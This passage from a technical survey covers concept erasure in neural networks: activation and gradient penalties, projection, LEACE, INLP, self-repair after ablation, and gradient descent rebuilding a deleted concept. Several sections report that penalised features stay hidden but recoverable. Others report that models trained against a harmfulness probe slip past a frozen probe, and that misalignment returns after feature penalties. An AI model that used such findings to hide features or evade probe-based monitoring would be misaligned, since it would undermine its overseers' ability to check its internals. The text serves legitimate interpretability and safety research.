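They also tracked the average activations for the four combinations of bird and background. Under the gradient penalty, the four averages moved but stayed apart. Under the gradient-times-input penalty, with the background direction re-estimated during training, the land and water averages for each kind of bird merged. A developer who wants to keep the concept readable from the activations can apply a *stop-gradient*, which treats the activation as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient. Training can then lower gradient times input only by changing how the network uses the concept.

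### An output that falls silent

A penalty can also act on the network's output, and changing a single bias may then be enough to satisfy it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* using a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input has 16 features, each present a tenth of the time with a size between 0.2 and 1. The encoder compresses them into a hidden vector of four numbers, and a ReLU layer rebuilds all 16 from it.

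Two of the features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions in the hidden vector. Together they contribute $(x_B - x_A)\,e_B$, where $e_B$ is B's direction and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the sizes of the two features. The sign still lets the ReLU outputs separate A from B. In the main experiments, Samanta and colleagues set these directions themselves and kept the encoder fixed from the start. They trained the output layer to reconstruct the input, then continued for another 5,000 steps with a penalty on the square of B's output. The loss still included B's reconstruction error, but the penalty had 16 times the weight of that error, so the loss was lowest when B's output was 1/17 of $x_B$.

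They compared this with three other methods on the same 30 models: projecting along $e_B$, applying LEACE, and multiplying B's output by 1/17. They measured detection by the AUROC of B's output, where 0.5 is chance.

| Intervention | Detection of B | Error on A | Average error on all features except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Projection along $e_B$ | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
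| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| B's output times 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Trained penalty, encoder frozen | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

The projection and LEACE more than doubled the error on A, because a linear edit that deletes B's axis deletes A's as well. The penalty didn't harm A, but the design guaranteed this. Each output has its own weights and bias, so with the encoder frozen, a penalty on B's output can't change any other output.

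Surprisingly, the penalty brought detection down to chance. The best response to it was to multiply the output by 1/17, which would have kept detection at 0.853 because scaling doesn't change which inputs score higher. Instead, training often pushed B's value before the ReLU below zero on nearly every input. The ReLU outputs zero for all these values and its gradient there is also zero, so little gradient was left to move the output back towards 1/17.

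Samanta and colleagues then reset one number, the bias of B's output, to its value before the penalty. Detection rose from 0.504 to 0.820. Resetting the weights of B's output but not the bias gave only 0.557, and resetting both restored the original 0.853.

The bias alone can determine whether B produces any output. Suppose B's value before the ReLU is $0.5x_B - 0.5x_A - 0.6$. An input with only B, at size 1, gives −0.1 and an empty input gives −0.6, so the ReLU outputs zero for both. If the bias rises from −0.6 to −0.1, the ReLU outputs 0.4 for the first input and still outputs zero for the second. In all 100 models of a separate set with the same opposed pair, B still raised its own value before the ReLU.

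Recovery in those 100 models was partial. With the bias reset and a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of inputs containing B. Perfect recovery is impossible with this encoder because an input with A at 0.3 and no B makes the same contribution to the hidden vector as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

Another experiment replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes B's output much larger. In the example above, B alone gives 0.1, but A alone, at size 1, gives 1.1. Detection across the 100 models was 0.159, far worse than chance. An output that becomes active again therefore shows recovery only if it also stays low when the feature is absent.

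Across 15 angles between A and B, from opposite to perpendicular, resetting the bias brought average detection to between 0.81 and 0.82, so recovery didn't depend on the directions being opposed. The reset worked less well in networks that had learned their own encoder, where detection fell from 0.795 to 0.540 after the penalty and rose to 0.658 with the bias reset. In networks with an extra trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the output, resetting the bias recovered almost nothing (0.538, against 0.787 before the penalty) because that layer had changed too.

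With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the result was close to the textbook shrinkage. B's typical output fell to about a twentieth of its original size, from 0.136 to 0.007, while detection barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851. Anyone judging by output size would have concluded that B was removed, but they could still have detected it by lowering the threshold.

### When the encoder can train too

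Freezing the encoder guarantees that the hidden vector still contains B, so the experiments above show where a penalty can hide a feature, but they don't show that networks generally preserve the features they suppress. Samanta and colleagues therefore repeated the suppression with the encoder training at the same rate as the output layer. The length of $e_B$ fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and resetting the bias now gave a detection score of 0.501. The score of a linear probe on the hidden vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The encoder lost some of B even when it trained at a hundredth of the output layer's learning rate, and the probe's score fell to 0.806.

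The penalty on B was not the main cause. The researchers unfroze the encoder in the suppressed models and trained it for 5,000 steps on different parts of the loss.

| Loss used for further training | Length of $e_B$ afterwards | Linear probe for B |
|---|---|---|
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B set to zero in the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
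| B's output only, including the penalty | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training the other outputs nearly erased B, provided B was in the inputs. The reason is interference. B shares four dimensions with 15 other features, so whenever it is present it disturbs their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, this adds

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, e_B^\top H e_B$$

to the loss, where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's size, $n = 16$, and the matrix $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each hidden direction. The cost grows with the square of the length of $e_B$, so training shortens it. Before suppression, reconstructing B was a reason to keep $e_B$ long. Once the ReLU had silenced B's output, that reason had largely gone. In a control where the encoder trained without any penalty, $e_B$ averaged 0.34, though it varied widely from model to model.

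B still hadn't disappeared. Gradient-boosted trees, a much more flexible kind of probe, detected it in the hidden vector with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. This refutes the claim that no reader could recover B, but the remaining signal was fragile. Adding noise at a tenth of the hidden vector's original typical size reduced the AUROC to 0.502, which is about chance.

The evidence comes from tiny networks with synthetic inputs. Resetting the bias also requires a saved copy of its old value. Samanta and colleagues tried raising an output bias in a small transformer too, but this makes the suppressed token more likely for every input, so the experiment doesn't test selective recovery.

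Whether training pushes the encoder to drop B or keep it also depends on the data. B was independent of the other features, so removing it could only improve their reconstruction. If B had helped to predict them, the same training could have rewarded keeping part of it. A developer who penalises sycophancy while the preference data still favour agreement faces this harder case.

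## What projection and ablation guarantee

A projection has no penalty weight to tune. It sets the component along the chosen direction $v$ to zero for every input, however strongly the training data reward the concept. Rescaling can defeat a penalty on the activation but not a projection, because a later layer that multiplies zero by 10 still gets zero. But the guarantee covers only one direction at one point in the network. The projection doesn't change the other directions at that layer, and it doesn't stop the next layer from writing along $v$ again.

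### Removing one direction, or many

The result also depends on which $v$ one picks. Take again the activations $h = (c+n,\ n)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is noise unrelated to it. The best probe points along $(1,-1)$, and projecting that direction out gives

$$h' = (c/2 + n,\ c/2 + n).$$

The old probe now outputs zero on every input. But the average activation still shifts by $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ when the concept appears, so a new probe can detect the concept. Projecting out the difference of means, $(1, 0)$, leaves $(0, n)$, which contains no information about $c$.

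Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with such leftovers by repeating the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. They used it to remove the difference between words associated with men and words associated with women from GloVe word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before projection and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85.0%.

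Every round deletes at least one more dimension. In the example above, a second round would project out $(1,1)$ and leave $(0,0)$, removing the noise too. In a test on BERT, a language model from 2018, *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of INLP aimed at parts of speech deleted 360 dimensions, yet a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. Repetition may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a single projection, based on the groups' averages, that hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

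### Equal averages

*LEACE* explains why averages work so well. It proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise.

One half of the proof shows that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant when all classes have the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. With a convex loss, the loss at an average output is never more than the average of the individual losses (Jensen's inequality). So replacing each activation with its class average never increases the predictor's average loss. If the class averages are equal, every activation is replaced by the same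 vector, and the predictor's output is constant.

LEACE is the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. For a concept that is either present or absent, it can be written as

$$h' = h - \bigl(f^\top (h - \mu)\bigr)\,p,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all activations, $p = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the pattern, and $f$ is the filter $\Sigma^{-1}p$, scaled so that $f^\top p = 1$. An ordinary projection measures and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE measures with the filter and subtracts along the pattern, which is what makes it oblique.

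In the example, $f = (1,-1)$ and $p = (1,0)$. The filter recovers $c$ without the noise, so if the concept is present half the time, LEACE turns $(c+n,\ n)$ into $(0.5+n,\ n)$. The ordinary projection gave $(0, n)$, which also removed $n$ from the first entry. That would be a loss if $n$ were something useful instead of noise. No affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) achieves linear erasure with a smaller average squared change than LEACE.

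*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that erasing a concept with two classes requires removing at most one direction. In the part-of-speech test, which had 18 tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

Averages that are equal over a whole dataset can still differ within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender could be unreadable across all professions and still readable among nurses. *LEACE* reports a test in which a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's vectors for their short biographies. The classifier recognised professions at different rates for women and men, and erasing gender cut the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, probably because the classifier found gender differences that remained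 within professions.

### What a nonlinear reader can still find

Suppose an activation has two entries, $x$ and $y$, both normally distributed around zero. In class 1 their standard deviations are 1 and 2, and in class 2 they are 2 and 1. Both classes have mean $(0,0)$, so the theorem already applies and LEACE would change nothing.

Yet $y$ tends to be the larger entry in class 1 and $x$ in class 2, if one ignores the signs. Guessing class 1 whenever $|y| > |x|$ is right with probability

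$$1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.70.$$

Taking an absolute value is a nonlinear step, so this doesn't contradict the theorem.

Even for linear readers, the theorem covers the loss but not measures such as accuracy and AUROC. In the same example, guessing class 2 whenever $x$ is above 1.36 is right 58% of the time, because large values of $x$ mostly come from class 2. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, which depends on how a score ranks pairs of inputs, one from each class. Suppose a score is always 0 in one class, and in the other is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both classes average zero, but the input from the first class scores higher in two thirds of pairs. A linear probe can therefore score somewhat above chance even when LEACE was applied correctly.

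Researchers have built erasers that block particular families of nonlinear readers, but these have not worked well against other families. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can block nonlinear readers in general without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

### How later layers write a direction back

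The rest of the network can also recover the concept nonlinearly. One ReLU unit can compute $\max(0, x)$ and another $\max(0, -x)$, and their sum is $|x|$. Four such units in an MLP are enough to compute $|y| - |x|$, which averages about 0.8 in class 1 and −0.8 in class 2. The MLP can add this output to the residual stream along any direction, including one that a projection has just cleared. A linear probe can then detect the concept again, as happened two layers after the LEACE edit in the waterbird experiment.

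This is even easier when the activation holds a second copy of the removed information. If the activation is $(c,\ 0.5c)$ and a projection sets the first entry to zero, a later layer can restore $(c,\ 0.5c)$ exactly by adding twice the second entry to the first.

One response is to erase the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The method fits and applies an edit at the first layer, then fits the next layer's edit on the resulting activations, and continues this way to the last layer. Fitting every layer on the unedited network can leave some of the concept behind, because each edit changes what later layers receive.

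Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, an open language model, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model relied on parts of speech. SAL, an older method that also guarantees linear erasure but ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24. Two edits with the same guarantee can do very different amounts of damage. A researcher who had tried only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

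Later layers also partly undo earlier ones when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of seven families of open models, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's contribution, and the cosine between the two contributions was typically about −0.2. The reversal grew or shrank with the previous layer's contribution. Deleting something from one layer's output can therefore change what the next layer writes, even without training.

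### Frozen networks that compensate

Researchers first noticed this when they deleted a part of a language model that seemed important and the output barely changed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual prompts. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer (the token's score before scores are converted to probabilities). A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

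The model in this experiment showed this *self-repair* even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, as an earlier guess had proposed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to ordinary text and to single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and deleting the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed.

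Perhaps 30% of the recovery came from normalisation, which involves no backup. Before computing logits, the model divides the activation by a number proportional to its length, so deleting part of the activation makes the rest larger after normalisation. For example, the vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so dividing by the length turns its second entry into 0.8. If the first entry is deleted, the length falls to 4 and the second entry becomes 1.

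The best-known example is from GPT-2 small, which has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of the preference for "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting them changes the logit margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual deletions added together, so a developer who tests heads one at a time would badly underestimate their combined effect.

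Whether such backups switch on is disputed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most were already active, partly offsetting the part that was removed. Suppose one part adds 2 to a logit and a later part always subtracts half of that, leaving a total of 1. Deleting the first part lowers the total to 0, a drop of 1 instead of the expected 2, even though nothing has switched on.

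To test whether downstream components act as a backup that switches on or as a counterweight, researchers asked four language models whether statements were true while turning the main true-or-false signal down in steps and then reversing it. A backup's response should stay flat and then jump, whereas a counterweight's should follow a straight line. Of 81 downstream neurons and directions, 68 reliably responded along a line, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. The 81 were chosen because they write words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fitted the counterweight description.

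On both accounts, an ablation removes less of a behaviour than the deleted part contributed, but they differ on how to predict the shortfall. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, one can partly predict it from the weights, because a counterweight's strength correlates with how closely its input weights line up with the signal.

### One direction removed from all 80 layers

These experiments mostly deleted components and looked at answers the model was supposed to give. A test from August 2026 is closer to the developer's problem. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave language models 100 requests with mildly objectionable premises, such as a request to draft an unkind message. Llama 3.3 70B responded to 42 with a clarifying question instead of an answer.

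He split the requests in half, computed a difference of means at layer 40 from one half, and projected that direction out at all 80 layers while the model handled the other half. Then he swapped the halves. He projected at every layer to stop later layers from adding the component back.

| Test half | Unedited | Direction projected out | Random direction projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
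| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The table counts replies that asked a clarifying question. Deleting a random direction made almost no difference, so the choice of direction matters. Adding the original direction to the activations at layer 40 raised the share of these replies from 40% to 86%.

Some of the behaviour nevertheless survived when the component along $v$ was held at zero throughout the network, so other directions must have carried it. The behaviour may take up several dimensions, or it may take up only one, and 50 examples may have been too few to estimate it precisely. The directions estimated from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so they were about 35 degrees apart. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

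### Too little effect, or broken text

Projection can also distort activations that don't contain the concept. It removes the component along $v$ measured from zero, but activations aren't centred on zero. Suppose activations without the concept lie near $(10,\ 0)$ and those with it lie near $(10.6,\ 0.8)$. The difference of means is $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length 1. The components along $v$ are 6 and 7, so projection moves both groups to $(6.4,\ -4.8)$. This removes the concept, but it shifts every ordinary activation by 6 to delete a difference of 1.

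Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, analysed ablation at a model's last layer, where only normalisation and the conversion to logits follow. Ablating $v$ there has the same effect on the choice of the next token as adding a fixed vector to the logits, multiplied by the cosine between $v$ and the activation. Last-layer activations share a large common component, like the 10 in the example. If $v$ overlaps with it, the cosine is far from zero on all text, and the edit changes harmless answers too. Once the changes outweigh the differences between the model's own logits, the model picks the same few tokens at every step. Gemma-2-9B fell into repetition on half of its prompts.

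The overlap can also make an edit too weak. Because $v$ has length 1, a larger share along the common component leaves less for the part that distinguishes the two groups. When Dang and Ngo ablated a refusal direction in Llama-3.2-3B, 86% of its replies to harmful requests still opened with a refusal. The average cosine was 0.32 on harmful requests and −0.28 on harmless ones, so the edit acted almost as strongly on the harmless requests, which it should have left alone.

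Subtracting a larger multiple of the component doesn't make the deletion more selective, because it increases the effect on ordinary prompts and on prompts that show the behaviour by the same factor. If the inputs that show a behaviour have only a small component along every direction whose deletion leaves ordinary text mostly unchanged, then deleting one direction at any strength can't remove the behaviour without also affecting ordinary text. The exact result holds only at the last layer, though activations can lie far from zero at earlier layers too.

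### When two concepts share a direction

Projecting out an unwanted concept's direction can weaken a wanted concept if the two directions overlap, even when the unwanted direction is estimated perfectly. If $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors for the wanted and unwanted concepts, with cosine $\rho$ between them, projecting out $v$ shortens $u$ to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. At $\rho = 0.9$ that is 0.44, so the wanted signal loses more than half its length.

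An oblique edit can do better. It can satisfy $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$ at once, keeping all of the wanted concept and none of the other. Samanta and colleagues show what this costs. Apply such a $P$ to the part of $u$ that is perpendicular to $v$:

$$P(u - \rho v) = Pu - \rho Pv = u.$$

The vector that goes in has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the one that comes out has length 1. So $P$ must stretch some activations by a factor of at least

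$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

| Cosine $\rho$ | Wanted signal left by an ordinary projection | Minimum stretch if the edit keeps all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0 | impossible |

The stretch also applies to noise and to anything else the network encodes along that line. The last row covers the two opposed features in the previous section's autoencoder, because the sign of $\rho$ makes no difference.

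How much this matters in a large model depends on the pair of concepts. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so removing one has a negligible effect on the other. Related concepts, such as sycophancy and politeness, are more likely to overlap, and a developer may well want to remove one and keep the other. LEACE minimises the average change to the activations, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular concept is preserved.

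### Reserving a place for the concept

The bound treats the two directions as given, but training determines them. A developer who knows in advance which concept to remove can try to train the network to represent it in a convenient place, then ablate it there.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this on a small autoencoder that compresses colours into four or five numbers and rebuilds them. The network scales each compressed vector $z$ to length 1. They picked the first axis, $v$, as the place for red and added a term to the loss for examples with the label "red":

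$$1 - z^\top v.$$

It is zero when $z$ points exactly along the axis. Another term penalises crowding among all the vectors. Only about 83 of 96,064 training samples had the label, and the labels were deliberately noisy.

Projecting out the axis after training raised the error on pure red from 0 to 0.28. A network that produced middle grey instead of red would have an error of 0.25. Lime, purple, cyan and the greys were unaffected, while the error on colours close to red rose in proportion to their similarity to red.

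A projection is easy to switch off, so Fraser and Wielopolski also zeroed the weights that write to the axis and read from it. This removed red but damaged cyan just as badly, with an error of 0.34, because nothing had kept other colours off the axis. They then trained a version with five numbers and added terms that push every colour away from the axis. These terms dominate early in training and clear the axis, then the pull on the labelled examples moves red onto it. In this version, zeroing the weights raised the error on red to 0.34 and left cyan intact.

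Those figures come from the most selective model among the best from 60 training runs per design. Across runs, Fraser and Wielopolski checked how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it. On average, similarity explained 95% of the variation in damage for projection and 86% for deleting weights, where the figure varied much more from run to run.

Gradient routing produces a similar arrangement by a different mechanism. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes multiplying the gradients during training by a mask that depends on the example. If the mask for examples about a dangerous subject is 1 in a chosen region of the network and 0 elsewhere, those examples change the weights only in that region. The developer can delete the region afterwards. The mask doesn't change the forward pass. If nobody labels an example as dangerous, it gets no such mask, and the whole network can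 learn the subject from it.

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the colour experiments, argues that anchoring gives a network no reason to hide things, a common worry about training on internal activations. The added loss, it says, only suggests where to represent red and doesn't discourage representing it. This argument fits the pull towards the axis better than it fits the terms that clear the axis, because for part of the training those terms push red away too.

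The larger gap is between colours and language. Red has a clear definition, and everything in the autoencoder must pass through a single bottleneck, which a transformer doesn't have. The summary leaves open whether anchored concepts would get around a deletion through the residual stream, or through attention to earlier tokens where the concept appears. Fraser and Wielopolski also leave open whether an ablated network keeps traces that would help someone restore the concept.

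## How training routes around a constraint

If a network keeps training after a projection deletes a concept, gradient descent can create a new copy of that concept. Fel and colleagues derive how this happens in a network small enough to solve by hand, then simulate networks with nonlinear layers to see what changes.

The smallest example is a two-layer linear network. An encoder turns the input into an activation, a projection removes the direction that holds an unwanted feature, and a readout turns the rest into the output. The input also contains core features, which the network may use.

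### A worked example

Let the input be two independent numbers, $x_c$ (core) and $x_u$ (unwanted), each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be

$$y = x_c + 0.5\,x_u.$$

Suppose a trained network holds the two features in separate coordinates, $h = (x_c,\ x_u)$, and reads them out with weights 1 and 0.5. Its error is zero. Now project out the second coordinate and keep training. The output drops to $x_c$, so the error, output minus target, is

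$$\delta = -0.5\,x_u.$$

The encoder still receives $x_u$ as an input, and the projection doesn't stop it from adding some to the first coordinate. If it adds $g\,x_u$, the first coordinate becomes $x_c + g\,x_u$. With the readout weight fixed at 1, the error is then $(g - 0.5)\,x_u$, and the loss, taken as half the average squared error, is $\tfrac12(g-0.5)^2$. Gradient descent raises $g$ at a speed of $0.5 - g$. Starting from $g = 0$, this gives

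$$g(t) = 0.5\,(1 - e^{-t}),$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps multiplied by a small step size.

| Training time $t$ | Weight of $x_u$ in the output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.0003 |

By $t = 3$ the network computes almost the same function as before the projection, even though the projection still sets the second coordinate to exactly zero on every input.

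The general rule has the same form. Write $w$ for the readout, $P$ for the projection and $W_u$ for the column of the encoder that multiplies $x_u$. Changing $W_u$ by a small vector $\Delta$ changes the output by $x_u\,(Pw)^\top \Delta$, so gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dW_u}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}(\delta\,x_u)\;Pw,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The vector $Pw$ is the part of the readout that survives the projection. It can't be zero if the network still reads $x_c$. The number $\mathbb{E}(\delta\,x_u)$ measures how strongly the error still varies with the concept. In a fully trained network it is zero until the projection removes the concept, and in the example it then jumps to −0.5.

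The right-hand side isn't proportional to the amount of $x_u$ already rebuilt, so the concept starts to return at the first step, even after a clean projection. If growth were proportional to that amount, a clean projection would leave nothing to grow from and the concept would return slowly. Fel and colleagues also tried a tilted projection that left some of the concept in place. This changed the starting point but hardly changed the speed of rebuilding, so estimating the direction more accurately won't prevent it.

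The new copy grows along $Pw$, the direction through which the readout already receives the core features, so two features that had separate directions before the projection now share one.

The old copy, meanwhile, gets no gradient. In the example, the encoder still writes $x_u$ into the second coordinate, and the readout still has a weight of 0.5 there. Switching off the projection at $t = 3$ would therefore give an output of $x_c + 0.975\,x_u$, which depends on the concept almost twice as much as the original network's output did.

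The analysis assumes that the concept starts with its own direction. A two-layer linear network trained from small random weights to produce a single number ends up using a single hidden direction, so $x_c$ and $x_u$ would share it from the start. To avoid this, Fel and colleagues give the encoder perpendicular columns, as a stand-in for pretraining.

### Why a very strong penalty gives the same result

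Now replace the projection with a penalty. Let the second coordinate hold $s\,x_u$, with $s = 1$ at the start, and add $\lambda s^2$ to the loss. With both readout weights fixed, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,(g + 0.5s - 0.5)^2 + \lambda s^2,$$

and gradient descent moves $g$ at a speed of $0.5 - 0.5s - g$. If $\lambda = 50$, the penalty pushes $s$ below 0.01 by $t = 0.05$, when $g$ has only reached about 0.02. From then on the term $0.5s$ is negligible and $g$ grows at a speed of $0.5 - g$, exactly as under the projection. A larger $\lambda$ shortens the initial phase.

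The same argument applies to any two-layer linear network with a fixed penalised direction $v$. A very strong penalty on the activation keeps its component along $v$ almost at zero, so the output depends only on the parts of the encoder and readout that a projection would leave, and those parts have the same gradients as they would under projection. Fel and colleagues state that a strong penalty on the gradient (the readout's sensitivity along $v$) also gives these dynamics. The three constraints differ only in what happens to the old copy.

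| Constraint | Old copy in the encoder's output | Readout's weight on it |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Unchanged, but the readout never receives it | Unchanged |
| Very strong activation penalty | Falls to zero | Nearly unchanged |
| Very strong gradient penalty | Nearly unchanged | Falls to zero |

For any positive $\lambda$, the loss above has its only minimum at $s = 0$ and $g = 0.5$, so a weak penalty leads to the same solution, but more slowly. The squared penalty discussed earlier left a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the concept because that network could represent it in only one place. Here the penalty drives its target to zero, but the output still depends on the concept as much as before.

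If the readout's weight on the old coordinate is also trainable, training can get around a finite penalty in the other way described earlier, by shrinking the activation on that coordinate and increasing the weight. But the penalty keeps that activation at a size proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the weight also grows at a rate proportional to $1/\lambda$. Rebuilding the behaviour in another direction doesn't slow down as $\lambda$ increases, so it is faster under a very strong penalty.

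### What stops the rebuilding

The network stops rebuilding the concept when its error no longer correlates with the concept. This happens once the network has restored the concept completely, but it can also happen because the network can do its task without it. For example, a classifier that has learned to label every confounded photograph correctly from the bird alone has almost no error left to correlate with the background. Until then, the error still correlates with the background, and under a fixed penalty the background direction in such a classifier did drift away from the penalised direction.

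Freezing the encoder also prevents rerouting. In the example, a network that can train only its readout can use only $x_c$ after the projection, so its loss stays at 0.125. However, the developer has to freeze every layer that could write a new copy, which also stops those layers from learning anything else. Adding an adapter to an earlier layer is enough to make rerouting possible again, even if the original weights stay frozen.

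Many unwanted features are partly predictable from wanted ones. In that case the network can recover some of its lost performance by using a similar core feature more heavily. Suppose $x_u$ has correlation $\rho$ with one combination of core features. Fel and colleagues solve this case for squared error with a fixed readout. With time scaled so that the uncorrelated case matches the worked example, the share of the original reliance that has returned by time $t$ is

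$$1 - \tfrac12\left(e^{-(1+\rho)t} + e^{-(1-\rho)t}\right).$$

The first exponential decays quickly. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the second decays much more slowly, because the core features already compensate for most of the missing concept, leaving little error. The best time to stop is when the extra weight on the similar core features peaks.

With $\rho = 0.95$, this happens at about $t = 1.9$. By then the network has regained 53% of its reliance on the concept, and only 2% of the loss that the projection caused remains. A feature uncorrelated with the core would have regained about 85% by the same time. With $\rho = 0.5$, stopping at the peak hardly helps, because 62% of the reliance has already returned, compared with 67% for an uncorrelated feature.

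In this model, stopping at the recommended time therefore preserves at most about half of the reduction in reliance on the concept, and only when other features can nearly replace it. Training to convergence restores all of the reliance. Fel and colleagues conclude that such interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining because fine-tuning is shorter. Even in fine-tuning, however, misalignment has returned after several epochs (passes through the training data) under penalties on internal features.

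### Every earlier layer receives the signal

A real network has many layers below the projection. In a residual network, gradients pass backwards through additions unchanged, so every block below the projection receives the same error signal, plus terms that pass through the blocks between it and the projection.

Most blocks end with a matrix that writes their result into the residual stream. Let $m_i$ be the vector that this matrix multiplies in block $i$. Fel and colleagues show that, just after the projection, the speed at which the matrix changes includes the term

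$$-\,(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}(\delta\,m_i)^\top,$$

where $w$ now stands for the combined effect of everything above the projection, treated as linear. If any entry of $m_i$ correlates with $x_u$, this term pushes the block to write $x_u$ along $Pw$. A projection after layer 20 of a transformer thus leaves 20 blocks, plus the embedding that feeds the first of them, where the concept can re-enter. An attention layer among them can also fetch it from other tokens.

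In the two-layer network, training left the old copy of the concept unchanged. In a residual network, the component along the deleted direction stays exactly fixed only in the output matrix of the last block before the projection. Earlier blocks can keep using that direction, because the blocks between them and the projection can still read it. Blocks after the projection can write along it again, unless further projections delete it there too, as in the 80-layer experiment on clarifying questions.

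The gradient formula for each block is exact if the blocks are differentiable and add their outputs directly to the stream, as they do in most current transformers. The growth of the new copy along a single direction $Pw$ is an approximation, most accurate at the start, because in a nonlinear network the direction that lowers the loss varies between inputs and changes as the upper layers train.

An older experiment fits this account. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to identify names of people, places and other entities in text. They ranked its neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect performance, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs of retraining, it was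 back at 0.915.

Lo and colleagues found that the concept had moved to earlier layers, often into neurons that had previously responded to similar words. One would expect this if the training signal that rebuilds the concept reaches earlier layers and builds on whatever already correlates with it there. But as in other relearning tests, the fast recovery alone doesn't show how much of the old concept survived, because the retraining data included entity labels.

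### Recomputing the direction during training

Since the rebuilt copy is linear, a new linear probe can find it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this in language models trained against a harmfulness probe. The activations shifted across the decision boundary of a frozen probe, while the direction of a probe that the researchers kept refitting turned by up to about 90 degrees during fine-tuning. A developer could do the same with a projection by periodically re-estimating the concept direction and projecting out the new one.

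Fel and colleagues tested this on a small residual network with one ReLU block below the projection and one above it. The inputs were six core features and one unwanted feature, all independent. The network predicted a yes-or-no label that depended on a weighted sum of these features and on chance. After ordinary training, they applied the projection and trained for another 6,000 steps, recomputing the direction every $K$ steps.

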